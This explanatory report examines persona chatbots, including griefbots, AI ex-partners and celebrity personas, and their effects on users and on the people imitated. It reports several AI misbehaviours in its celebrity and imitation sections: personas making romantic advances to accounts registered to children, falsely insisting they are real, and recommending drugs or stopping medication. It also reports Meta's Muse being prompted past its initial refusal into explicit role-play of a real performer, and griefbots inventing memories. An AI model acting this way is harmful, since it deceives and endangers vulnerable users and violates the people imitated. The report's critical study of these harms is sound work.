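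Several mourners wanted to resolve something left unfinished with the person who had died. One man, who had never been close to his father, wondered how a frank conversation with him might have gone, and found the simulated one "strangely therapeutic". Another, who had lost his fiancée eight years earlier, said he used the bot to refresh his memory of her so that he could connect with that memory, not with the bot. His account blurs the line between external and internal bonds, since he used a bot to strengthen the bond he kept with her in his mind.

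Many users said that they still valued their friends and families and that the chatbot added to those relationships, although the researchers had worried that users would withdraw from other people. They could talk to it at night and bring up the same loss as often as they wanted. Most still preferred a human therapist for help with grief itself. The man who had lost his fiancée warned that in acute grief you are "not in your right mindset" and might use such a tool in a way that harms you.

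The most dramatic improvement was in a widower who had felt suicidal. He said that his Replika girlfriend, a chatbot that didn't imitate a real person, saved his life, and with its encouragement he began visiting his parents and going to restaurants again. Some of the comfort people get from griefbots may therefore come simply from having a patient listener. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of imitation, and it didn't measure anyone's grief before and after. It would also have missed most people who tried a griefbot, disliked it and stopped, because the researchers recruited active users.

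### First person or third person

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* describes a more controlled comparison by Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder. They asked 16 bereaved adults aged 22 to 50 to describe a dead relative or friend, then had each participant text with two griefbots for about 20 minutes per bot. One spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them. Each participant used both, partly so they could compare the two approaches for the same person, and the researchers varied the order.

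GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher checked them, lightly edited some, and pasted them into a Zoom chat. Participants knew this. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, which limited a conversation to about twenty replies. The personas were also thin because they relied on a short description rather than the dead person's messages.

Some participants were deeply moved. One woman said that the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise. Participants generally preferred the first-person version because it felt more immediate, but one found it "almost too real" and chose the third-person version, which felt less like an impersonation.

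Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the bot had got it. Almost any caring relative might say that, so it is weak evidence that the bot was a good likeness, but it felt right to the participant. Another bot got the facts about a man's stepfather right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man said, "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore."

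Many participants ignored the third-person mode, which seems like an obvious safeguard because it keeps reminding users that the person is gone. They called the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" straight after it had introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandparent. One man asked it, "What would you tell me if you were here?" He also disliked having a stranger announce itself as his grandfather's representative. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

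A company that switched its griefbots to third-person mode might therefore change users' behaviour less than it expected. The mode may still be useful, since some participants valued the distance, and it could matter more over months than in a single conversation. Manning and colleagues tested only one wording, and a narrator that sounded less official might have worked better.

Several participants feared that they or others would come to rely on a first-person griefbot, though they mostly worried about other people. One woman thought her brother, who was still asking how the dead person could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an explanation, and that "no answer would ever be enough." She may be right, but nobody in the study used a griefbot for long enough to become dependent on it.

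The sample also included few, if any, of the hardest cases. Only two participants had lost the person within the past year, and nine had done so at least five years earlier. None chose a spouse or a child. In the research that Hewson and colleagues reviewed, bonds with the dead were more likely to bring distress after the loss of a child or an unexpected or violent death. The study's results may not apply to someone like Jang Ji-sung, who met a simulation of her seven-year-old daughter in a South Korean television documentary in 2020.

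### Months of use and altered memories

Li and Lan interviewed 26 Chinese users with much more experience. All had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and nine for a year or more. Most said it brought relief. One woman compared hers to a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and had felt guilty ever since. When she talked to the AI version, she felt her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real.

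Some mourners turned to a griefbot because other people had stopped listening. When one woman tried to talk about her grandfather's death, a friend told her, "What's done is done." Her experience is consistent with the stigma that Hewson and colleagues found around continuing bonds with the dead. A griefbot gave these mourners somewhere private to grieve, but it also made it easier for them to stop seeking support from people who knew them.

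Users were often wary of becoming dependent. One man feared that if he came to treat the bot as his dead friend, he would be hurt again when he remembered that it was only an AI. When a bot got shared memories wrong, users tended to remember that it was an AI, though another man put his bot's forgetfulness down to the age of the uncle it imitated. One worry is that a better imitation would make fewer mistakes and so remind users less often.

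The griefbots also changed what people remembered. Users chose which memories to enter, the bot brought them up again, and the repetition made them more vivid. One said that chatting with her AI grandmother had "deepened the precious memories between us". The bot didn't bring up memories that users left out. The woman who corrected her AI father's way of speaking said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that.

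Mourners idealise the dead even without AI, and Hewson and colleagues describe this as one of the ways the relationship can develop. A griefbot reinforces the idealisation by replying as the improved version of the person. A son may already remember his harsh father as kinder than he was. If he removes the harshness from the bot's persona, that kinder father can reply to him, and may even apologise for things the real one never regretted.

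A griefbot may also invent memories. A woman showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and the bot replied that it had been very windy that day. It said it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. The scene was plausible and affectionate, and with her grandmother dead, nobody else could confirm it.

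Li and Lan point to research showing that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories. That makes a similar effect from griefbots plausible, but their interviews don't establish how often it happens. The woman with the scarf noticed the problem, but someone who had fully accepted an invented memory would have described it to the interviewer as real. Interviews will therefore tend to miss the most serious cases. To find them, researchers would need to record what users remember before they first use the bot, and later check which details came from it.

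The way people use griefbots may increase the risk. In the Colorado study, participants often asked about things they had forgotten or had never known about the dead person. Users are least able to catch an invented answer to questions like these.

### What researchers have yet to measure

No published trial appears to have assigned mourners at random to use a griefbot or go without one, and no study appears to have followed users for years. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles and reported benefits that included reductions in grief and depression. But the articles covered many kinds of support, from online support groups and therapy to virtual reality, so those benefits can't be attributed to griefbots.

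A trial of griefbots needs a control group because most people's grief eases with time. If a hundred mourners used a griefbot for a year and ninety no longer had severe symptoms at the end, about ninety might have reached that point without it. A useful trial would also include a group using a chatbot that listens without imitating anyone, to test whether the imitation adds anything. It would measure symptoms of prolonged grief at the start and after a year, and keep track of people who dropped out.

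Such research is feasible. In *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief*, Eisma, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) studied an app for bereaved parents. In an earlier randomised trial, access to the app had reduced symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress in the short term. They surveyed users at three, six and twelve months. Many people who use griefbots can take part in a similar study, since parents who had lost a child were able to. The Colorado team has begun further studies, including one on mental health, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper.

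Until results arrive, the case for griefbots rests largely on their resemblance to things therapists already do. Hatherley and colleagues suggest using them in the "empty chair" exercise, in which a patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it. They also suggest that patients could build a griefbot as a form of art therapy, much as some make a scrapbook. A therapist would be there to notice if the patient stopped treating the griefbot as make-believe. Hatherley and colleagues don't recommend using current systems this way, and they acknowledge that there is too little evidence to show that griefbots are safe or helpful.

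The resemblance to art therapy is a weak argument for griefbots. In *Care of Bereaved Persons*, Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione (2026) reviewed trials of help for the bereaved. The review covered 169 trials, according to epocrates' summary, *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026). The evidence was strongest for individual psychotherapy with adults. For writing, music and art therapies, it was conflicting or insufficient, or showed no benefit. A griefbot might still help as part of psychotherapy, but that would need its own trial.

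There is even less research on children. Only 15 of those 169 trials included any, and the youngest person Li and Lan interviewed was 17 and used a chatbot of a celebrity. Yet children already talk to griefbots. One man in the study by Xygkou and colleagues had built a simulation of his father, and on special days he let his older daughter, who had never met her grandfather, talk to it. She came away with questions that the simulation couldn't answer, and her father explained what he could. Unlike an adult who had known the dead person, she had no memories to compare the simulation with, and depended on her father to tell her what was true.

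Little is known about how griefbots affect people in the first weeks after a death. One study in the review by Hewson and colleagues found that continuing bonds with the dead worsened mourners' mood soon after the loss and improved it only later. If griefbots have the same effect, the comfort people report five or ten years after a death would be a poor guide to the first month, when mourners may also be least able to judge whether a griefbot is helping.

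The effects of a cloned voice are just as uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from text conversations, although some users in Li and Lan's study recreated a relative's voice from old recordings. *The Sound of Grief* reports finding no scientific literature even on listening to genuine recordings of the dead. On Reddit, some people describe old voicemails as a comfort, while others find them too painful to play.

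### A second loss

A griefbot usually works only as long as a company keeps running it, whereas a mourner can keep letters and photographs for life. OpenAI cut off Project December's access to its model in 2021, and companion services in China closed in July 2026. Hewson and colleagues describe a similar problem with online memorials, whose users feared losing the person again if someone deleted the content. Losing a griefbot could be worse, because it replied to the mourner, perhaps every day.

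The loss can also be gradual. One man Xygkou and colleagues interviewed had talked about his stepfather's death with a Replika friend, an invented character. In its last months it began giving odd replies and acting as if it were angry with him, and he couldn't work out why. If it had been imitating his stepfather, he might have felt rejected by the man he was mourning.

Some griefbots are easier to save than others. If a daughter has written her father's persona as a page of text for a general-purpose assistant, she can move it to another assistant, although the persona will sound different on a different model. A persona that exists only inside a company's app may disappear if the app shuts down.

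Mourners may also want to stop using a griefbot, and the service's design can make this easier or harder. Popular Science's *Do 'griefbots' help mourners deal with loss?* describes Seance AI's griefbot as intended for short-term use, to give a sense of closure. The company You, Only Virtual, by contrast, has promoted the idea of never having to say goodbye. The article also raises the worry that giving up a griefbot could feel like a second death. The mourner would have to decide when that happens.

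## What personas of ex-partners and celebrities do to users

People who build a persona of an ex-partner are also coping with a loss, but the person they miss is alive, may still be in their contacts and often chose to leave. Many psychologists now accept that a continuing bond with the dead can be healthy, but the evidence on following an ex's life after a breakup is much less encouraging. Fans who talk to a persona of a celebrity differ from both groups because most have never met the celebrity.

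### Talking to an AI ex

Users of ex.skill have given various reasons for recreating an ex. Zhang reported that one user felt much better after finally saying things left unsaid. Another realised, after chatting with the persona, that the real partner had been less ideal than they remembered. A woman uploaded thousands of messages and went through "another break-up", which she said helped her see the relationship more rationally and move on. Others seem simply to have missed their ex. One man worked on his AI ex-girlfriend all night, and when she "appeared" on the messaging app WeChat, he wrote that his efforts had been worth it.

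The woman said she had finished with her persona, while the man had put his in an app where people normally talk to friends and family, with no obvious point at which he would stop. Why someone makes a persona may matter as much as how good the imitation is.

These press anecdotes come from people who were willing to describe their AI exes publicly, so users who felt foolish or worse afterwards are probably missing, and nobody followed up a few months later. No published study appears to have measured how people fare after talking to a persona of an ex. *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, noted no actual harm, but the trend was only weeks old at the time.

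Critics in China call it emotional infidelity when someone keeps talking to an AI ex after starting a new relationship. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant whom Zhang quoted, disagreed. She considers longing for a past relationship normal, and thinks it isn't cheating as long as it doesn't harm the current partner. She said couples could even use the persona to think about what went wrong before, but warned that attachment to a digital ex could keep people from forming healthy relationships with real partners. Although messages to a persona can't lead to a reunion, as secret messages to a real ex can, a new partner might still mind the hours, the intimacy and the secrecy. Zhang didn't quote any partner who had been in that position.

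### Brooding and watching an ex online

The nearest evidence comes from research on what people do after a breakup without AI. Psychologists distinguish brooding, which is going over a loss repeatedly without resolving it, from reflection, which is trying to understand it. In *Attachment Styles and Personal Growth following Romantic Breakups*, a 2013 questionnaire study, brooding correlated with breakup distress at 0.80. Reflection correlated with distress at only 0.38, and even that link seems to exist because people who reflect also tend to brood. The two habits correlated at 0.47, and 0.80 times 0.47 is about 0.38, the correlation we would expect if reflection were linked to distress only through brooding. So among people who brood equally, those who reflect more should be no more distressed.

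The 0.80 figure calls for some caution because someone who is very distressed about a breakup is almost bound to dwell on it, so distress may cause brooding as well as result from it. The distinction is still useful for judging personas. A user who asks his AI ex every night why she left is using it to brood, whereas the user who saw that the real partner had been less than ideal learned something.

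Looking at an ex's social media is more like using a persona, since it also gives people a version of the ex without the ex's participation. Marshall (2026) investigated this in four studies with 762 people in total. In the first, people who actively looked at an ex on Facebook were more distressed within three months of the breakup and again six months later, especially if they had an anxious attachment style (a tendency to worry about abandonment). In an experiment, she had people think about observing an ex on social media, which worsened their mood and made them more jealous.

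The other two studies tracked people from day to day. One followed 77 British undergraduates who had gone through a breakup in the previous two years, according to PsyPost. Every night for a week, they recorded whether they had searched for their ex's profile or come across a post, and how they felt. Across the two studies, deliberate searching was linked to more breakup distress that day and the next, while coming across a post was linked to a worse mood on the same day. In McMaster University's *Unfollow your ex*, Marshall calls the lingering distress a "next day emotional hangover."

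Part of the link may exist because distress leads people to monitor their ex. Jesse Fox and Robert Tokunaga surveyed 431 Facebook users, and those most distressed by a breakup were the most likely to monitor their ex, according to PsyPost (2015). Marshall's experiment and the next-day pattern make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation, but a bad week could still make someone both search for an ex and feel worse the following day.

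### What changes when the ex replies

A persona of an ex should cause less jealousy than the ex's social media profile. PsyPost explains that the jealousy in Marshall's experiment came from social media in particular, which often shows an ex with possible rivals, and not from thinking about the ex alone. A persona made from old messages contains no new information about the ex, such as photos with a new partner.

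A persona of an ex also appears only when the user opens it, unless the app sends notifications. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2020) interviewed 19 people who had run into upsetting reminders of a breakup online. Even those who had done everything they could think of to remove an ex still saw reminders of the ex on social media, sometimes several times a day. Users of a persona can avoid unexpected reminders like these, but they have to seek the ex out, and in Marshall's research deliberate searching had the longer after-effect.

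A persona's replies may also provide company, which a profile can't. *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024) reports interviews with 21 people about the end of romances and friendships. Many wanted to cut digital ties, and one felt "a lot better" after unfollowing an ex. Many also badly wanted company, and one wished for "somebody to talk to, not even for advice." A persona of an ex gives users someone to talk to, but it imitates the person they may be trying to get away from.

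That company can be hard to give up. Some of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had left an invented AI partner and gone back because they were lonely, one of them after about a year. A woman who couldn't stay "broken up" for more than a few days said, "It feels like taking drugs." Her companion didn't imitate anyone, but if it had imitated an ex, she would also have been going back to that relationship each time.

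A company can end the relationship too. Li Linlin, 24, cried for days when Chinese firms shut down their companion services in July 2026. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye, Fortune reported. Earlier that year, when developers retired older models, other Chinese users complained that their companions had turned cold and unfamiliar. If the companion imitates an ex, such a change could feel like a second break-up.

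A persona can also make up a flattering reason for someone's disappearance and hint at a reunion. Closure, a chatbot for people whose partner, friend or recruiter vanished without explanation, asks a few questions about that person and then plays them. For 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*, a reporter told it about a man who had stopped texting her after a first date. The persona said it had liked her but panicked, and had thought about her a lot. When she suggested going out again, it said it would love to, though it was still scared. The persona had no information about why the real man had stopped texting.

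The same contrite manner was worse with an abusive ex. When the reporter described a violent man who had threatened to murder her, the persona's first message said how much it missed her. In another test she wrote that she was suicidal, but no crisis line appeared until she said so more explicitly. The company's founder, Anna Iokhimovich, called this a bug and fixed it. The apologies, however, were deliberate. She said the persona was "not confronting in any way", to avoid causing further distress, and was meant to give people the closure they couldn't get from the real person. At least one reviewer did feel "surprisingly content" after the imitation of an ex apologised and explained himself.

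A chatbot can help after a breakup without imitating the ex. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults either to a single conversation with a chatbot called overit, which typically lasted about 20 minutes, or to questionnaires only. Overit asked about the breakup, picked out a belief such as "I'm not good enough", and challenged it. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points from about 35 in the chatbot group and by 3.7 points in the questionnaire group. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for one conversation. After a month it had shrunk to 0.26, mostly because the questionnaire group kept improving.

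The trial is limited because a third of the participants dropped out before the one-week survey and the average breakup was almost 18 months old. The comparison group also talked to no one, so any attentive listener might have helped as much. Even so, people who received no help improved by 7.3 points in a month, which is a reason to be careful with the stories about ex.skill.

The two chatbots also reflect opposite ideas of what a hurt person needs. To make overit challenge people, Menzel and colleagues gave it separate instructions for each phase of the conversation and used a second call to the model to check whether it had questioned the user's belief. They needed these measures because a model told both to comfort and to challenge tends only to comfort. A persona of an ex has the same tendency, and if its maker writes an agreeable character, nothing counteracts it. The persona can then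 be easier to win round than the real ex, as the Chinese user found.

### Imagined conversations in therapy

Therapists also use imagined conversations with absent people. In the empty-chair exercise, which Hatherley and colleagues considered for griefbots, a patient might tell an ex-husband what his affair did to her, then change seats and answer as him. If he apologises, she knows that she made up the apology. Working out what he would say is part of the exercise, and it may show her that he would never have apologised, or that she no longer needs him to. The therapist chooses when to try the role-play, can stop it if the patient begins attacking herself, ends it within the session, and talks it over with her afterwards.

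An AI ex removes most of these limits. The model writes the other half of the conversation, so the user learns what a model predicts instead of what she herself believes. The AI ex is also available at two in the morning, when nobody is there to notice that the conversation is going badly. Inner dialogue can go badly without AI too. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Talking to an AI Mirror* that it can create a helpful distance from painful feelings or amplify them, depending on the context and the person's state of mind.

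Their own experiment adapted the empty-chair idea, using each person's future self as the imagined partner. They randomly assigned 180 people to talk to a generic AI counsellor or to one of two chatbots that played the person's future self and copied their way of writing. People were more emotionally and intellectually involved with the copies of themselves, and the copies' believability helped to explain this. The experiment measured involvement, not recovery. If an ex's familiar voice has the same effect, it would strengthen a helpful exercise but also make a bad habit harder to break.

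Makers of ex personas could adopt some of the therapist's limits. For example, Overit ended conversations after at most 18 turns. An AI ex could do the same, and could also leave the apology to the user.

### When a celebrity answers

A fan can follow a singer for years, know the names of her pets and be miserable when she cancels a tour, without the singer knowing that the fan exists. Psychologists call this one-sided bond with a public figure a parasocial attachment, and it can hurt when it ends. Researchers measure "parasocial breakup" distress with statements such as "Now that [the character] is off the air, I feel sad", which *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups* used with viewers of the weight-loss show *The Biggest Loser*.

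Before chatbots, most of what a fan received from a star, such as interviews and posts, was public, and fans could discuss what it meant. A persona of the star replies to one fan privately, as often as the fan likes, about personal matters such as an exam or a quarrel with a parent. The star is still unaware of the fan, so the bond remains one-sided, but the attention the fan gets in a two-way conversation with the software may strengthen it.

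For many fans this is probably harmless fun, like the blink-182 adoption story on Character.AI, whose author knows it is fiction. The risk is greater when fans take the star's advice or affection seriously. Parents who spoke to Fortune (2023) worried that a celebrity's familiar face would make false information more believable to children. No study appears to have compared the same chatbot with and without a famous identity, so the size of that effect is unknown.

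### Tests with accounts registered to children

Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested what such personas would say to a child. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Each account listed the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which listed 13, the site's minimum. For each child, the researchers picked ten chatbots that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They talked to each chatbot for 15 minutes, mentioning the child's age within the first five, and then had longer conversations with the 26 most responsive. In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful replies.

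| Type of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A persona of the singer Chappell Roan told a 14-year-old that their age difference didn't matter |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | A persona of the American football player Patrick Mahomes denied being an AI |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | The Mahomes persona offered a 15-year-old cannabis sweets |
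| Mental health risks | 58 | Rey, a *Star Wars* character, suggested that a 13-year-old stop taking her antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A persona of the internet personality Sam Hyde helped plan the humiliation of a transgender classmate |

The total covers all fifty chatbots, only about a dozen of which imitated real people. The researchers didn't report a separate count for these, so the figures can't show whether celebrity personas behave worse than invented characters. The list of fifty doesn't appear to include Roan or the actor Timothée Chalamet, whose persona made romantic advances to a 12-year-old.

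The count of 669 harmful replies doesn't measure what a typical teenager would encounter. Each reply counted separately, so one romantic conversation could add dozens, and the categories ranged from simulated sex to excessive praise. The longer conversations were with the chatbots that had engaged most readily, and either the researchers or the chatbot might raise sensitive subjects. Because no real children took part, the test shows what the chatbots would write to a child but not how a child would react. It does establish that popular personas could give accounts registered to minors replies that no responsible adult would give.

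According to Futurism, Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, replied that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior" but accepted that the company had a responsibility to keep making the platform safer. He also said that the groups hadn't consulted the company before publishing and had ignored the site's purpose as entertainment, including "creative fan fiction and fictional roleplay." Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025) reports that a spokesperson called "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because the exchanges aren't between two humans. The company removed the user-made Chalamet and Roan personas.

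The objection about typical behaviour is fair as far as the rate of harm goes, but the objection to the word "grooming" is weaker. No adult was trying to gain access to a child, but a 12-year-old could still learn from a chatbot that secret romances with grown men are normal. In late October 2025, eight weeks after the report, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted to set a precedent that "prioritizes teen safety".

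### Mistaking the persona for the person

Calling a persona fictional is a poor defence when the persona insists it is real. In a transcript in *Character-Ai*, the web version of ParentsTogether Action's report, a researcher posing as a 15-year-old told the Mahomes persona that his mother said it was an AI, not the real Patrick Mahomes. The persona replied that she should "stop watching so much CNN" and must be losing her mind.

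Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician who advised the two groups, said that almost every companion in the test claimed to be real. She described a product that may carry a disclaimer "but is programmed to mislead the consumer." But developers don't have to program the denial specifically. The real Mahomes would laugh at the idea that he was an AI, so a model that continues his side of a conversation is likely to do the same. Some of Character.AI's celebrity personas also had voices very close to the real ones, which would make the denial more convincing.

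No one appears to have counted how many users believe that they are in touch with the real person. Adults who build a persona themselves can hardly make this mistake, but someone who comes across a finished one could. In 2023 Meta offered an AI character named Billie with the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. A mother asked her nine-year-old daughter why the character had a different name. "Maybe because she doesn't want people to know it's her because she's famous", the girl said. She took the name for a disguise, not a sign that Billie wasn't Jenner. A notice on the screen may work no better with a child her age, particularly if the persona can explain it away.

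## What happens to the people imitated

Kendall Jenner licensed her face to Meta, but most imitated people have agreed to nothing, and they often find out about a persona by accident, if at all. The harm to them depends a great deal on who else can talk to it. A public persona can lead strangers to someone's home or expose a grieving family to a false version of their child. A persona on a former partner's phone may never affect the person it imitates in any way they notice.

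### Contact with strangers

James Florence Jr., an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women online between 2008 and 2024, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. He knew the women personally, and two were minors when he began. He set up at least three chatbots that used the name, image and personal details of one of the women. The chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with strangers on several platforms and told them how to contact or find her. A Guardian story collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 916* reported that she was a university professor and that the chatbots invited men to her home for sex.

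Most of Florence's campaign involved no chatbots. He stole women's photos, altered them to look pornographic, and posted them with names and home addresses. He also ran impostor accounts and hacked into real ones. For another victim, he himself did much of what the chatbots did, inventing a persona that described her sexual preferences and posting her address with an invitation to strangers.

Florence didn't need AI to direct strangers to a woman's home, but the chatbots let those strangers ask questions first and get answers in her name, even when he was offline. That probably made the invitation more convincing than a posted address alone, though prosecutors did not report how many men used the chatbots or whether any of them came to her door.

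In July 2025 a judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. He had pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, so we can't tell from the sentence how much the chatbots contributed to it. Many of his victims were still receiving threatening messages from people who had come across what he made.

### Sexual use

A sexual persona can affect the person it imitates even if it never gives out an address. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports that Vanniall tested Meta's assistant Muse by posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. She had in mind a real convention where a drunk fan had gripped her and started pulling her towards the bathrooms, letting go only when she mentioned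 security.

Muse at first refused to play a version of Vanniall who never said no, on the grounds that her professional work was not consent to this. But after light prompting, it generated a sexually explicit role-play in which her persona accepted every advance, including at a convention. Earlier in the chat, Muse had summarised her public complaints, including that she often can't get deepfakes of herself taken down.

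Vanniall was looking for a failure, so her test can't show how often fans get the same result, and it doesn't show that fans who rehearse this way treat her worse afterwards. But her worry is reasonable, because a fan who has practised with a persona that always agrees may expect the same from her. Vanniall, who sells her attention to fans, also objects that Meta makes money from a sexually active AI while restricting what real adult performers can post.

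### Distress to relatives

In October 2024, a Google alert led Drew Crecente to a Character.AI persona with his daughter Jennifer's full name, her yearbook photo and a button inviting users to chat. Her ex-boyfriend had murdered her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. In The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), Crecente recalled "looking for a big flashing red stop button".

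He emailed the company, his brother Brian complained publicly on X, and Character.AI announced the same day that it was deleting the persona. By then nearly 70 people had been able to chat with it, according to Futurism's *Ghast in the Machine*. Other families might wait longer. The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024) quotes WIRED's report that the site sometimes took a week to investigate and remove a persona that broke its rules.

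Crecente never talked to the persona. He was distressed that it existed and that a company might be making money from his murdered daughter's name. He didn't recognise the maker's username and did not look into who it was, so the motive is unknown. The maker may have meant to be cruel or may have known nothing about the murder.

Crecente was still upset 18 years after his daughter's death. He told the Post that it took a lot to shock him, but "this was a new low." He had spent those years running a charity in her name, and had kept the alert running to follow mentions of her. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, told Business Insider that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness is still very painful many years later.

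Other parents have had similar experiences. In March 2025, Megan Garcia was suing Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself minutes after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Her lawyers found personas of Sewell on the site with a simple search, Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement published in Futurism's *Insult to Injury*, Garcia said that seeing them "traumatizes me all over again." The site had also hosted personas of two British teenagers, Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered by two other teenagers. A foundation set up in Molly's memory called the personas "sickening".

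News coverage had made all these teenagers' names widely known, which may be why strangers made personas of them. Joaquin Oliver was also a murdered teenager, but his parents made his persona, which the journalist Jim Acosta then interviewed. Some bereaved parents, then, want a persona of their child if the decision to make it is theirs.

### False statements

The biography for Jennifer Crecente's persona described her as a video game journalist who kept up with entertainment news, but she had died in her last year of high school. Her father suspected that an AI had written the text and confused her with her uncle Brian, who founded the games site Kotaku. He thought the mistakes were irrelevant. Similar mistakes could matter more to a living person, whose friends and employers might believe them.

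Outrageous false claims may do less damage than plausible ones. Few adults would conclude from the Patrick Mahomes persona that the real quarterback offers cannabis sweets to 15-year-olds. But when the AI in the Personal Imitation Game mentioned a museum exhibit, a friend of the man it was imitating started to wonder whether the man had been to New York. If a persona of an ex-boyfriend explains that he left because he was afraid of commitment, the user could easily repeat this to mutual friends as fact.

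*Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on how people form impressions of someone when an AI communicates on their behalf. Some people take the AI's behaviour as confirmation of what they already thought of the person, some change their opinion to match it, and others judge the person and the AI separately. People who know they are talking to a companion persona might be better at judging the two separately, but nobody seems to have tested this. There also appears to be no documented case of someone losing a job or a friend because of something a companion persona made up.

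### Exposure of confidences

A persona built from private messages contains things the imitated person told the recipient in confidence. The recipient already has those messages, so the imitated person is exposed only when someone else gets access to them.

The company running the service may be the first to see the imitated person's secrets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that Noé Campo, who built the companion site Seewa AI in three weeks, can read every conversation on it. That investigation concerned users' secrets, but anyone who pasted an ex's messages into such a chat would also be giving the developer the ex's secrets.

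Makers can also expose the messages by letting friends try the persona. If the persona uses retrieval, the model has the original texts in its prompt and may repeat them almost word for word. Shirvani and colleagues use the term "output privacy" for how far someone could reconstruct the original data from a chatbot's replies, and they think the problem is especially pronounced for clones that people make of themselves. A persona of an ex could have the same weakness, but the ex, unlike someone cloning themselves, would have had no chance to leave anything out of the data.

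There appears to be no recorded case of a companion persona revealing an imitated person's secrets to others. That is weak reassurance, because someone whose secret got out would have trouble tracing it to a persona they had never heard of.

Wellyanto and colleagues, whose own study used other people's private messages, explain the objection using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. When people share information, they rely on the norms of the setting. A man who texts his girlfriend about his father's drinking expects her to read the message, and perhaps to mention it to a close friend. He hasn't agreed to let an AI company store the message under its own rules on retention and legal access.

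They propose that messaging platforms handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person in a chat, respect a refusal for that conversation and withdraw access later. This would help with tools that connect directly to a message archive. It would not stop a maker from using screenshots or typing out from memory what an ex once told her, and ex.skill requires only the typed memories.

### Loss of control over one's own character

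People can be imitated without their consent even when the persona is accurate and well-meant. In 2023 the American psychologist Martin Seligman received an email from a former graduate student, Yukun Zhao, whose team in China had built a "virtual Seligman" without asking or telling him. The team had started with 15 of his books, according to Politico's *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People*. Zhao wanted it to help people in China with anxiety and depression, because confidential therapy was hard to get there.

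Seligman, then 81, shared the chatbot with his family and closest friends to check whether its advice was as good as his. He said his wife "was blown away by it". He came to accept it, and described this kind of legacy as "as close to immortality as a scientist can come."

The Belgian psychotherapist Esther Perel learned about the chatbot imitating her when a friend forwarded her a blog post by its creator, Alex Furmansky, an entrepreneur in Southern California. He had built it from her podcasts and used it to counsel himself through a heartbreak. Perel discussed the chatbot in public and called it "artificial intimacy". Politico reported that both she and Seligman had decided to accept their chatbots, but this seems too strong for Perel. She was tolerating hers for the time being, but her representative said that she had neither endorsed nor helped Furmansky and could still sue him.

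Seligman was happy with his persona, but he still wanted to choose who could make one. Other AI companies had asked to license his work, and he had refused because he didn't know or trust them. He made an exception for Zhao because they were old friends.

Both were in an unusually strong position. Their personas drew on books and podcasts they had published, and Zhao thought Seligman's endorsement would bring in users, which gave Seligman some influence over the project. A man whose ex-girlfriend has uploaded his messages has no endorsement that would attract users. Some observers objected strongly even to these mild cases. The legal scholar Tim Wu told Politico that using AI to impersonate people without their approval was "something close to body snatching."

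### How people feel about being cloned

In *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), Patrick Lee and colleagues named this unease "doppelganger-phobia", an aversion to the idea that a clone could exploit or displace the person it copies. They also described "identity fragmentation", a threat to someone's sense of being a single, unique person. The study was speculative, so it recorded people's reactions to the idea of a clone more than their experience of having one.

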